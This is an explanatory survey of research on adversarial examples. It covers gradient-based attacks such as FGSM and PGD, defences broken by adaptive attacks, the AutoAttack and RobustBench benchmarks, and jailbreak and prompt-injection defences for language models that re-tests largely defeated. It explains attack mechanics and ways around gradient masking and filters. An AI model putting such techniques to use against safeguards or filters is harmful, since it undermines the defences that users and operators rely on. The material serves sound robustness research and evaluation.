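# Can training alone fix adversarial vulnerability in deep learning? The disagreement among robustness researchers

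## What is adversarial vulnerability, and what would count as fixing it?

Adversarial vulnerability is the tendency of a machine-learning model to fail on inputs that somebody has altered to make it fail. Such an input is called an *adversarial example* if a person would still judge it correctly. The model is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on very many adjustable values, called weights, which are set by training on examples. Neural networks can recognise photographs, hold conversations and play board games, often as well as people do, but an imperceptible change to an input they handle correctly can make them fail. Researchers have studied the problem in image-recognising networks since about 2013 and still disagree about how to fix it. Some expect more or better training to remove it. Others want to alter the trained network directly or put safeguards around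 it.

The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, labeled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers added a faint pattern computed from the network itself, it labeled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though the two pictures look the same to the eye. According to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, the change was too small to alter the picture in the 8-bit form in which computers ordinarily store images, and existed only in the more precise numbers that went into the network. Larger changes can survive printing and re-photographing, as in OpenAI's example of a picture of a washer that a classifier labeled a safe.

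These attacks are older than deep learning. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls them evasion attacks and dates early known examples to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and attacks on simple spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups, one around Battista Biggio and one around Christian Szegedy, independently worked out how to compute the damaging change from the model's own mathematics. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, recalls coining the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write Szegedy's paper. He now prefers to use it for any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it started as a normal picture. A photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a good vision model tagged only as "material", counts in this wider sense, but most experiments use altered versions of normal pictures.

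### What the attacker may do

A claim that a model resists attack means little without a *threat model*, which states what the attacker may change, what the attacker knows and how much effort the attacker can spend. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that without one a proposed defence is often either impossible to refute or trivial to refute, since an attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. Researchers usually distinguish a white-box attacker, who knows everything about the model including its weights, from a black-box attacker, who can do little more than send inputs and observe the outputs. Limited knowledge hinders the black-box attacker less than one might expect, since NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries.

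For images, the limit on change is normally a *perturbation budget*, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change allowed to an input. The standard test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as horse, ship and truck. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. The usual budget lets the attacker change every one of them by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, about 3%. Goodfellow's reason for the budget is that nobody can afford to have people label every attacked image, so researchers keep the change small enough that the original label should still hold and score the model against that label. This is a more practical reason than the one people often assume, which is to keep changes invisible.

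*Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks tried. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network classified 94.78% of clean test images correctly, but none under attack at a budget of 8/255. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure because someone may find a better attack, particularly an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence.

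*Attack success rate* measures the same thing from the attacker's side, as the share of attempts that produce the intended failure. Researchers use it mostly where there is no single correct label, as with language models, and it is less reliable there. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that many automatic scoring methods count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless.

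### How an attack finds the harmful change

It helps to begin with a classifier far simpler than a neural network. Suppose it multiplies each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by a weight and adds up the results; a total above zero means "cat", below zero "dog". Let every weight be 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative. An attacker who wants a cat called a dog lowers each value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises each value that has a negative weight by the same amount. One such change moves the score by about 0.0003, which is nothing. But all of them push the same way, and together they move it by

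3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

although no pixel has visibly changed. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, as it is in the commonest classifier of this type, an image that was 70% cat is now 47% cat, and the label flips. Random changes of the same size do almost nothing. With the direction of each shift left to a coin toss, most of the pushes cancel and the score typically moves by under 0.02.

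Goodfellow and colleagues give a general formula in which the score moves by ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight and *n* is the number of input values. With the same budget per pixel, an attacker can therefore move the score further on larger inputs. The researchers also trained handwritten-digit classifiers on images with random noise added, at the same strength per pixel as the attack. These networks still misclassified between 86% and 90% of attacked images.

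Near any given image, a deep network's output has a slope with respect to each input value. That slope can stand in for the weight, even though the network does not compute one weighted sum. The panda attack took a single step along these slopes, a procedure called the fast gradient sign method. Goodfellow and colleagues took its success as evidence that deep networks fail because they behave too much like the simple classifier above. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later found evidence that this explanation is incomplete. An image and its attacked copy did not lie in the same linear region of the network, and the network's output bent more along the direction of attack than along a random one. The weighted sum shows how many tiny changes can add up to a large one, but it does not establish what happens inside a deep network.

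If the slopes change along the way, the attacker does better to take short steps and recompute them after each. This is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that relies on slopes alone. It works on the loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the correct answer. Training changes the weights to bring the loss down. The attack leaves the weights alone and changes the image to drive the loss up. The update is

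xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

Here xₜ is the image after *t* steps, *y* its correct label, θ the network's weights, L the loss and α the step size. The gradient ∇ₓ L gives, for each input value, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry because, if the loss is approximated as linear, the most harmful step under a per-pixel limit changes every value by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to the edge.

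If one value in the picture has a brightness of 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8 lets it end anywhere from 92 to 108. The attack starts from a random point in that range, say 103. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses ten steps of 2/255 to attack images during training. With steps of that size, if the gradient for this value stays positive, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. If the gradient later turns negative, the value comes down again. The other 3,071 values move at the same time, each according to the sign of its own gradient.

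Even with a thousand steps, the attack isn't guaranteed to find the worst image in the permitted range. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They concluded that better attacks, if they exist, are hard to find by following gradients. Their evidence is empirical and comes from images, whose pixel values can change by small fractions. Text can't be changed so gradually, because each word is either replaced or left as it is, and Rando and colleagues note that gradient methods are less effective there.

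### What "training alone" can mean

The most hopeful version is ordinary training, without attacks, using more data, larger networks and more computation. On this view, adversarial examples are a symptom of imperfect learning and will fade as learning improves. But the network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy shows that classifying normal images correctly does not by itself protect against attack. More varied data has not been enough so far either. Salvatore and colleagues point to CLIP, which learned from a massive collection of images with accompanying text and is still vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that there is little reason to expect resistance to attack, because the usual training objective does not require it.

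*Adversarial training* trains a model on attacked inputs, generating new attacks as the model learns. Goodfellow and colleagues based half the training objective on clean images of handwritten digits and half on copies attacked with the one-step method. The model's error rate on such attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues replaced the single step with PGD and trained the weights to keep the loss low even after the attack has raised it.

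Adversarial training recomputes the attacks against the model's current weights because a fixed collection of attacked images is easy to learn. Goodfellow remarks that the defender usually wins when the attacker has to move first and the defender can train on the result. The hard case is an attacker who moves second, with access to the finished model, and recomputing the attacks during training is meant to prepare the model for it.

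A third proposal is to keep adversarial training but use far more data than the original dataset contains, much of it synthetic. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, whereas Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million generated images in the same style. This slightly stretches the word "alone", since the image generator is a second trained model, but the generator runs before the classifier is trained and is not part of the finished classifier.

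Each of these proposals could succeed or fail independently of the others. Someone who doubts that scale alone will help may still think well of adversarial training, and someone impressed by the gains from adversarial training may doubt that more synthetic images will add much to them.

### The rival programmes

*Model editing* means changing chosen weights, neurons or internal directions of a trained model instead of retraining it broadly. In language models, some of this work is called representation engineering. Researchers look for a direction in the network's internal activity that predicts an unwanted answer, then use it to prevent that answer. The appeal is that if a weakness has a specific location in the network, researchers should be able to remove it there without changing the rest.

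*External processing* covers anything outside the model that cleans, randomises, screens or restricts its inputs or outputs. For images, the most ambitious form is purification, which passes an input through a generative model meant to remove the attacker's change before classification. For language models, the common form is a separate classifier that checks the user's request or the draft answer and blocks anything it flags as dangerous.

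The programmes overlap. An edit can be found by optimisation, the same gradient-following that trains a network, and it then differs from a light round of retraining only in degree. A purifier is itself a trained network, and a screening classifier can undergo adversarial training like any other. Some researchers run adversarial training on a language model's internal activity instead of its input, so the attack targets the same internals that editors modify. The programmes still differ in the finished system they produce. Training reshapes weights throughout the network, editing alters a few chosen parts, and purification or screening adds a component in the path. This difference matters to attackers too, because a white-box attacker facing a purified classifier has to get past both networks, and may compute gradients through both.

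### What "fixed" can mean

Carlini and colleagues give three common reasons for testing models this way: to defend against attackers, to learn how a model behaves in the worst case, and to measure how far machine abilities are from human ones. Each reason implies a different standard for calling the problem fixed.

Researchers concerned with the worst case use the strictest standard, *no errors within a budget*. Random testing cannot show that a model meets it. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion, whereas an attacker searches for the failure. The standard is exact, and a single counterexample refutes a claim to have met it. Its weakness is that the budget can exclude trivial changes. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) observe in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example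 Research* that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel, which hardly anyone would notice, counts as a large change on the usual measures. A model could therefore make no errors within the budget and still fail on such changes outside it. Carlini and colleagues accept that the test is narrow but defend it as a minimum, since a model that fails it will almost certainly fail more realistic tests.

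Attacks inside the budget can also change what an image appears to show. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people pictures that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images levels off near 90%. In roughly a tenth of cases, the altered picture no longer fitted its original label. To score 100% on that test, a model would have to keep giving such pictures their original labels, for example "horse" for a picture that no longer looks like a horse.

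This is an argument for a second standard, *robustness equal to a person's*. Salvatore and colleagues judge that networks are still nowhere near it after more than a decade of work, but they add that the evidence shows only that the changes which fool networks do not fool people. Nobody can compute the gradient of a human observer, so nobody knows how people would fare against images optimised against them in the way that PGD optimises images against a network. Goodfellow objects to the standard because people fall for optical illusions and a good machine ought to be harder to fool.

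The security motive suggests a third standard, that *attacks take too much effort to be worthwhile*. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which works every time and takes no skill or knowledge of machine learning. Subtly altering the sign so that cars misread it, as researchers had worried an attacker might, takes skill and may not work on the car in question. Criminals do seem to prefer simple methods. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation.

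By this standard, a defence is good enough if attackers would have to spend more to beat it than they would gain. Whether it meets that standard depends on what they stand to gain and whether they can reuse a successful attack. Goodfellow points out that an attacker who finds one input that works can send it repeatedly, so a model with 99% robust accuracy may protect its owner much less than one would expect from that figure.

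Much of the disagreement about remedies depends on which of these standards people have in mind. A classifier with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would match Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate for people but still fail the no-errors standard on one image in ten. A screening filter that stops most casual fraud might satisfy a bank even if the network behind it had zero robust accuracy when attacked directly. Rando and colleagues describe the same split over language models. Developers point out that newer models are harder to attack than older ones, and Rando and colleagues reply that this is mostly progress on average-case failures, with the worst case barely improved. Only the budget standard has an agreed test, so the debate over image classifiers relies largely on robust accuracies at 8/255, even where the real question is cost.

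## Why have so many reported fixes failed when tested again?

A model's robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it. A defence may score well because the model has become harder to fool, or because the attack was weak, was chosen before the defence existed, or could not get a useful gradient. Readers cannot tell which from the published number alone. Researchers who retested published defences with better attacks have repeatedly found that the original test was at fault.

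### Defences that hid the gradient

Defensive distillation is an early example. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained one network normally, then trained a second on the probabilities the first assigned to each class. On one network they studied, the success rate of attacks fell from 95% to under 0.5%. They credited this to a reduction, by a factor of 10³⁰, in the gradients an attacker would use.

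But a network can have tiny gradients and still make all its old mistakes. A classifier gives each class a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 2 points. The wrong class then has a probability of about 12%, and the gradient of the usual loss is proportional to that probability. If every score is multiplied by 100, the classifier makes the same decision on every image because the order of the scores doesn't change. But the lead is now 200 points, and the wrong class's probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the gradient is also zero. PGD moves each pixel according to the sign of its gradient, so it never moves from its starting point.

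Distillation inflated the scores in much the same way. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner scaled the scores back down and made two other minor changes to a standard attack. The network then gave 96.4% of handwritten digits the label they had chosen. Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced three new attacks that succeeded every time, with or without distillation.

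Researchers call this effect *gradient masking*. An attacker can also get around it without using the defended network's gradients. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) reports that the fast gradient sign method failed when run directly on a distilled network. It worked when the researchers computed the changes on an undistilled substitute, trained to imitate the distilled network, and then sent the resulting images to the distilled network.

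In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that were claimed to withstand a white-box attacker but had no mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on a design that spoiled the gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those seven completely and the other partly, within the limits that each defence's designers had set for the attacker.

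One of the seven replaced each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. A slight change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged and occasionally flips a digit, so there is no slope, or gradient, for an attack to follow. An attacker can approximate the missing gradient by running the image through the real encoding to get the network's output, then computing the gradient as if the encoding were a smooth ramp. Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. The designers had measured 50% accuracy under attack with the encoding alone. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to zero at the same budget.

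Another defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random choice is a poor guide to the next, so the attacker averages over several:

∇ₓ E[ f(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

Here *t* is the random transformation, *f* is the classifier's output and the tᵢ are *k* separate random draws. Averaging cancels the effects specific to each draw and leaves a direction that works for most of them. The designers had dismissed an attack over so many random choices as "computationally impossible". Their own strongest attack had left accuracy at 32.8%, but averaging reduced it to zero.

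The two defences that did not hide gradients were Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and a close relative of it. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either below what its designers had claimed, and adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at roughly the usual budget. Adding the ones-and-zeros encoding to adversarial training made it less robust. The encoding's designers reported 80% accuracy for the combination, but the better attack cut this to 30%, because the model had trained against an attack too weak to find its real mistakes.

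Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of a hidden gradient:

- A one-step attack beats a many-step attack.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one.
- Random guessing finds errors that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not help the attacker.
- Even an unlimited budget does not bring accuracy to zero.

None of these should happen if the gradient attack is working properly. The 80% claim had shown one of them from the start, since images prepared against a different network had already cut accuracy to 67%. Other researchers began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, showed that a defence can show none of the five and still be unsound, particularly if it injects random noise into the network. Athalye and colleagues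 had themselves warned that the list might not catch every case.

### Adaptive attacks that did not adapt

After 2018 most designers accepted that they had to attack their own defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences from leading conferences, chosen to cover a range of ideas. All thirteen proved much weaker than reported, and most did no better than a baseline model.

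Many designers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Several had tested with attacks that raised a loss only loosely tied to misclassification, so even a perfect search could have ended on an image the network still classified correctly. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. Their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers and usually followed the gradient of a better-chosen loss. Since no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences, they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

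### What AutoAttack and RobustBench standardised

Also in 2020, Croce and Hein automated as much of the testing as they could in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They blamed many bad evaluations on settings chosen by hand, above all PGD's step size. Their version of PGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. At set checkpoints, if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, it halves the step size and goes back to the best image found so far.

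They also replaced the usual loss, which large scores can flatten, with a ratio:

DLR = − ( z_y − highest other score ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

z_y is the correct class's score, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. The value turns positive when a wrong class scores higher than the correct one. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies the numerator and denominator equally, so the trick that defeated earlier attacks on distillation has no effect here.

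AutoAttack combines these ideas with existing methods. It runs PGD with the usual loss, PGD with the new one, an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the model, and a black-box search that uses no gradients. Each attack is run only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. On more than 50 models from 35 papers, AutoAttack measured lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, with two exceptions. The drop was more than ten percentage points for 13 of the models. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

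*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) built a public leaderboard around AutoAttack. It fixed the datasets and perturbation budgets (8/255 for CIFAR-10, 4/255 for the larger images of ImageNet) and ran the evaluation independently instead of taking designers' figures. This made scores comparable across a large number of models for the first time. At publication, the top entries were all variants of adversarial training.

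To keep its scores reliable, the RobustBench leaderboard excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models that behave randomly, and models that run an optimisation process on each input before answering. AutoAttack may fail against these for reasons unrelated to robustness, and no standard substitute works across all of them. The best-known benchmark in the field therefore leaves out a large share of the rival programme of external processing, including much of purification. A defence's absence from the leaderboard is not evidence against it, but readers have to judge whatever custom attack its designers used.

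The standard test can overestimate robustness even for eligible models. One network keeps only the largest few values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes its output change abruptly when the image changes slightly. Its designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack measured 18.5%, and the black-box part of AutoAttack alone, restarted 30 times instead of once, reduced this to 7.4%. The benchmark now prints a warning whenever the black-box search finds noticeably more errors than the gradient attacks did. RobustBench's website also invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, which it describes as impossible to standardise "by definition". This partly reconciles the project with Tramèr and colleagues. Automatic testing works fairly well for a restricted family of models, but someone still has to design an attack for more unusual ones.

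A different complaint is that the test is too harsh. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that even simple detectors spot nearly all of AutoAttack's images at 8/255, and argues that such attacks would therefore rarely succeed in practice. But AutoAttack doesn't try to evade detectors, so the result is little evidence of how they would perform against an attacker who knows about them. The paper also reports, more convincingly, that AutoAttack becomes less effective as image resolution rises, which is a reason not to apply conclusions from CIFAR-10's small images to larger ones.

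### The same pattern in language models

Language models face two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, users try to make a model break its safety rules. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or web page, to divert it from the user's task. By the mid-2020s researchers were mostly testing defences against both with fixed collections of old attacks, or with general-purpose automated attacks given little computing power. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that this left the field worse off than image research had been a decade earlier.

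They re-tested 12 published defences of four kinds:

- instructions added to the prompt, for instance to mark off the user's request from outside text
- further training on examples of known attacks
- separate filter models that screen what goes in or comes out
- hidden checks whose contents the attacker is not supposed to know

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks tuned to each defence raised the rate above 90% for most defences. The lowest rates were 71% against one filter and 76% against one hidden check. The rate against that check rose to 95% once the attackers knew how it worked. Nasr and colleagues presented the study at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

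The study also included a public competition with more than 500 participants. On a subset of cases where people and an automated search could be compared, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the people 100%. An automated test can therefore miss many successful attacks. The result doesn't show that a typical person is the better attacker, because it compares the pooled efforts of hundreds of people with one program. For images, simple programs find harmful changes far more reliably than any human could.

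The second group matters most to the question of whether training can solve the problem. Those models were trained on attacks that their designers had mostly prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues compare them to early image defences that failed because they trained on fixed or weak attacks, and note that adversarial training gives meaningful robustness only when it generates new attacks as the model trains. Their results are evidence against training on a stock of old attacks, but leave that stronger method largely untested in language models.

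*Adaptive Adversaries*, an ICML 2026 benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li, isolates the effect of letting an attacker adapt. It kept the same 21 scenarios, attacking models and defending models throughout and varied only how many attempts counted. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time when only the first attempt counted, and 8.3–19.0% of the time over 15 rounds, in which the attacking model could read earlier replies and change its approach. A one-shot test would have rated these models close to perfect. Even the higher rates were far below the 90% that Nasr and colleagues found, so a defence need not fail that badly when tested again.

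### Why language models are harder to test

Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in a 2025 workshop paper, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, that these problems have become harder at every stage.

The problem is harder to define for language models than for image classifiers. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong and the change to the image is within a set limit. There is no comparable definition of a "harmful" answer. There is also no natural limit on the input, since the aim is for a model never to give certain answers, whatever the input. Some researchers even let the attacker retrain the model, which would make no sense for an image classifier because anyone can ruin a classifier by retraining it.

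The worst attack is also harder to find in language than in images. Mądry and colleagues could train against the worst change within 8/255 per pixel because they could search for it efficiently. There is no efficient way to find the worst text input, and many of the most effective attacks come from people using conversation and persuasion. Designers therefore train against known attacks.

It is also harder to tell whether a language model's defence works. Researchers commonly use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and that judge can make mistakes or be vulnerable to attack itself. In the extreme case, a designer could build the same judge into the defence and block every answer it labels harmful. The defence would then get a perfect score even if harmful answers still got through. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a second team may be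 unable to repeat the first team's test on the same system.

Rando and colleagues gave the paper a blunter title for ICML 2026, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. That title is too strong, because if nobody can measure robustness well enough to show progress, nobody can rule it out either.

Its account of rival views is more balanced. Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to stop than image attacks, since a language model only has to avoid certain outputs, while an image classifier has to label everything correctly. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can split a dangerous request into innocent-looking questions. Others say the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from simplified versions to real security problems. That seems at least partly right, but it doesn't make the real problems any easier to test. Prompt injections can be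 easier to test than other attacks because the attacker often wants a specific action, such as sending an email. A simulated office can record whether the agent did it, without anyone having to define harm.

### What the failures prove

A successful attack refutes a claim about one system under one threat model and shows that the original evaluation was inadequate, but it doesn't prove that defences of that kind cannot work. Tramèr and colleagues say that they do not regard the techniques behind the thirteen defences they tested as worthless, and that some versions may yet improve robustness.

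Some defences held up when tested again. Adversarial training withstood the methods that broke other defences at ICLR. Croce and Hein lowered the scores of nearly all the models they tested, but about three-quarters of them lost ten points or less. People tend to remember the failures, and the defences in the famous re-tests were chosen to make a point about evaluation, not to estimate how often a whole family of defences fails.

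We learn more about a family of defenses from a failure when the re-test reveals a cause that all its members share. Hiding the gradient is the clearest case. It leaves the network's mistakes in place, so anyone who gets a usable gradient another way will find them. Designers therefore have good reason to abandon the idea altogether. The argument against text filters is weaker. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections looked harmless out of context, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of ordinary text. This problem affects any filter that reads the text by itself, but a filter with more context might do better.

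The best evidence that a defence can survive adaptive testing comes from systems that restrict what an AI agent may do. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against prompt injection, using a language model that repeatedly rewrote its attack based only on whether each attempt had worked. Attacks on one filter, PIGuard, succeeded 0% of the time in the fixed test and 28% in the adaptive one. On one agent, five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero, but only Progent, which checks each action against a set of permissions, also did so against the adaptive attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent on a different agent, where it cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written specifically against the defence succeeded 2.6% of the time.

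These attackers were much weaker than the ones who broke the 12 defences. Nasr and colleagues also tested PIGuard, and broke it 71% of the time when the attacker had the filter's confidence score. The two tests used different agents, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that results depend heavily on the attacker. Narisetty and colleagues used one small model and one hand-written attack, and say their result does not establish that this type of defence is harder to beat. It's fair to call Progent unbroken so far, but the record justifies scepticism about any new defence that only its designers have tested.

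### What a credible test now requires

A designer first has to state the threat model and the exact claim, and release enough code for others to check it. The adaptive attack comes after the defence is final. If the designer then patches the defence, the attack has to be redone, because an attack designed for the old version isn't adapted to the new one.

Researchers should also combine attacks image by image, counting an image as correctly classified only if every attack fails on it. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on 30 of 100 images, with no overlap. Each attack alone leaves 70% accuracy, but an attacker who can use both leaves 40%, which is the robust accuracy. For image classifiers, a sensible minimum is to run AutoAttack and check for the five warning signs, adding a custom attack for any defence that the standard test cannot handle.

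With language models, the attacker needs many attempts and some human help, and somebody has to check that the apparent successes are real. Using more than one attacking model also helps. By pooling three, Jain and colleagues found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one found alone. Practice is beginning to change, and *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defence for AI agents, optimises a separate attack against every defence it compares. But according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of agents still use a fixed attacker, and most leave out how often the defence blocks legitimate work, even though a defence that stops 95% of attacks would be useless to most people if it also stopped 40% of normal activity.

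Researchers disagree about how much computing power to allow the attacker. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust if breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one, and Nasr and colleagues discount protection that a day on a cluster of processors can overcome. They are right if the standard is no errors within a budget. But if the aim is to make attacks uneconomic, the effort required matters, and researchers should report it along with the attack's success rate.

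All this takes expert time, which is one reason weak tests have persisted. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured whether AI agents could do the work instead. Its agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code, and a stronger language model broke 21% of the real ones. Those figures date from March 2025, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. If current systems do much better, designers could use them to seriously attack every defence before publishing it.

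## What causes the vulnerability, and which remedy does each explanation suggest?

Researchers who disagree about the remedy usually disagree about the cause first. If training leaves accidental flaws in a network, better training should remove them, and someone who could locate the flaws might edit them out. But a network may also fail because it has learned real patterns in its data that people don't use, and more ordinary training would then make it rely on those patterns more. A newer view is that networks classify far too wide a range of images as cats or dogs, so every photograph is close to an image the network would misclassify. If so, any method that narrows the range should help.

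Other possible causes are a shortage of training data, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, and superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) treats the role of high-dimensional geometry as an open question. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes the vulnerability to superposition.

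### Patterns that people do not notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are not Bugs, they are Features*, argued that attacks work by reversing patterns that really do predict the right answer. They define a feature *f* as anything that assigns a number to an image *x*. With two classes, written *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

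E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is also robust if it still agrees after the attacker has made the worst permitted change δ:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature helps a network predict the correct label, but a small change to the image can make it misleading. Suppose that cat photographs are on average 1% brighter than dog photographs on one scattered half of the pixels and 1% darker on the other half. Nobody would notice, but combined across all 3,072 values in an image, the pattern could identify cats quite reliably. An attacker who may change each value by 3% can easily reverse this pattern but can do very little to a pair of pointed ears. Ordinary training rewards a network for using either clue, because it counts only correct answers.

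To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues tried to make a version of CIFAR-10 that contained only robust features. They started with an adversarially trained network, whose last internal layer turns each image into a list of numbers that the network uses to choose a label. For each training image, such as a frog, they adjusted the pixels of an unrelated image until its list nearly matched the frog's, then labeled the result "frog". Any features the robust network ignored were left over from the unrelated image, so they didn't help predict the label. The researchers then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, without attacks. As a control, they built a second dataset by the same steps from a conventionally trained network.

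Ilyas and colleagues limited the length of the attacker's change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), with pixel values from 0 to 1. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly across the image, moves each value by about 2/255.

| How the network was trained | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, length 0.25 | Accuracy under attack, length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
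| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, "robust" images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, control images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data gave a network some robustness under ordinary training, so the data must be part of the cause. But the method can't replace adversarial training, because it needs an adversarially trained network to make the images, and most of that network's robustness doesn't carry over to the network trained on them.

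Later tests with stronger attacks reduced the figure further. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the robust dataset and tested networks trained on it with AutoAttack. They measured about 19% accuracy against perturbations of length 0.5, close to the original result, but only 12.4% under a per-pixel budget of 4/255, which is half the usual one. They concluded that data alone does not account for the vulnerability.

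### Learning from wrong labels

In the other experiment in the 2019 paper, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered every CIFAR-10 training image until a conventionally trained network classified it as the next class on the list. The network classified pictures of birds as cats, for example. They then relabeled each image to match the network's mistake. To a person, every image in the resulting dataset looks mislabeled, since the pictures labeled "cat" all show birds.

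They trained a new network on this data and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels. A network that had learned from the visible shapes would call a real bird "cat" and score close to zero. The new network scored 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. It gave the shifted label, which had been paired with those shapes in training, only 16.2% of the time. It had apparently learned to recognize cats from the faint changes that made the first network classify bird pictures as cats, and what it learned also worked on real cats.

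The result reversed when the changes were made against an adversarially trained network. A network trained on that version of the data gave the true label 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5%. This would make sense if the robust network does not respond to the faint patterns, because attacking it would then not add any.

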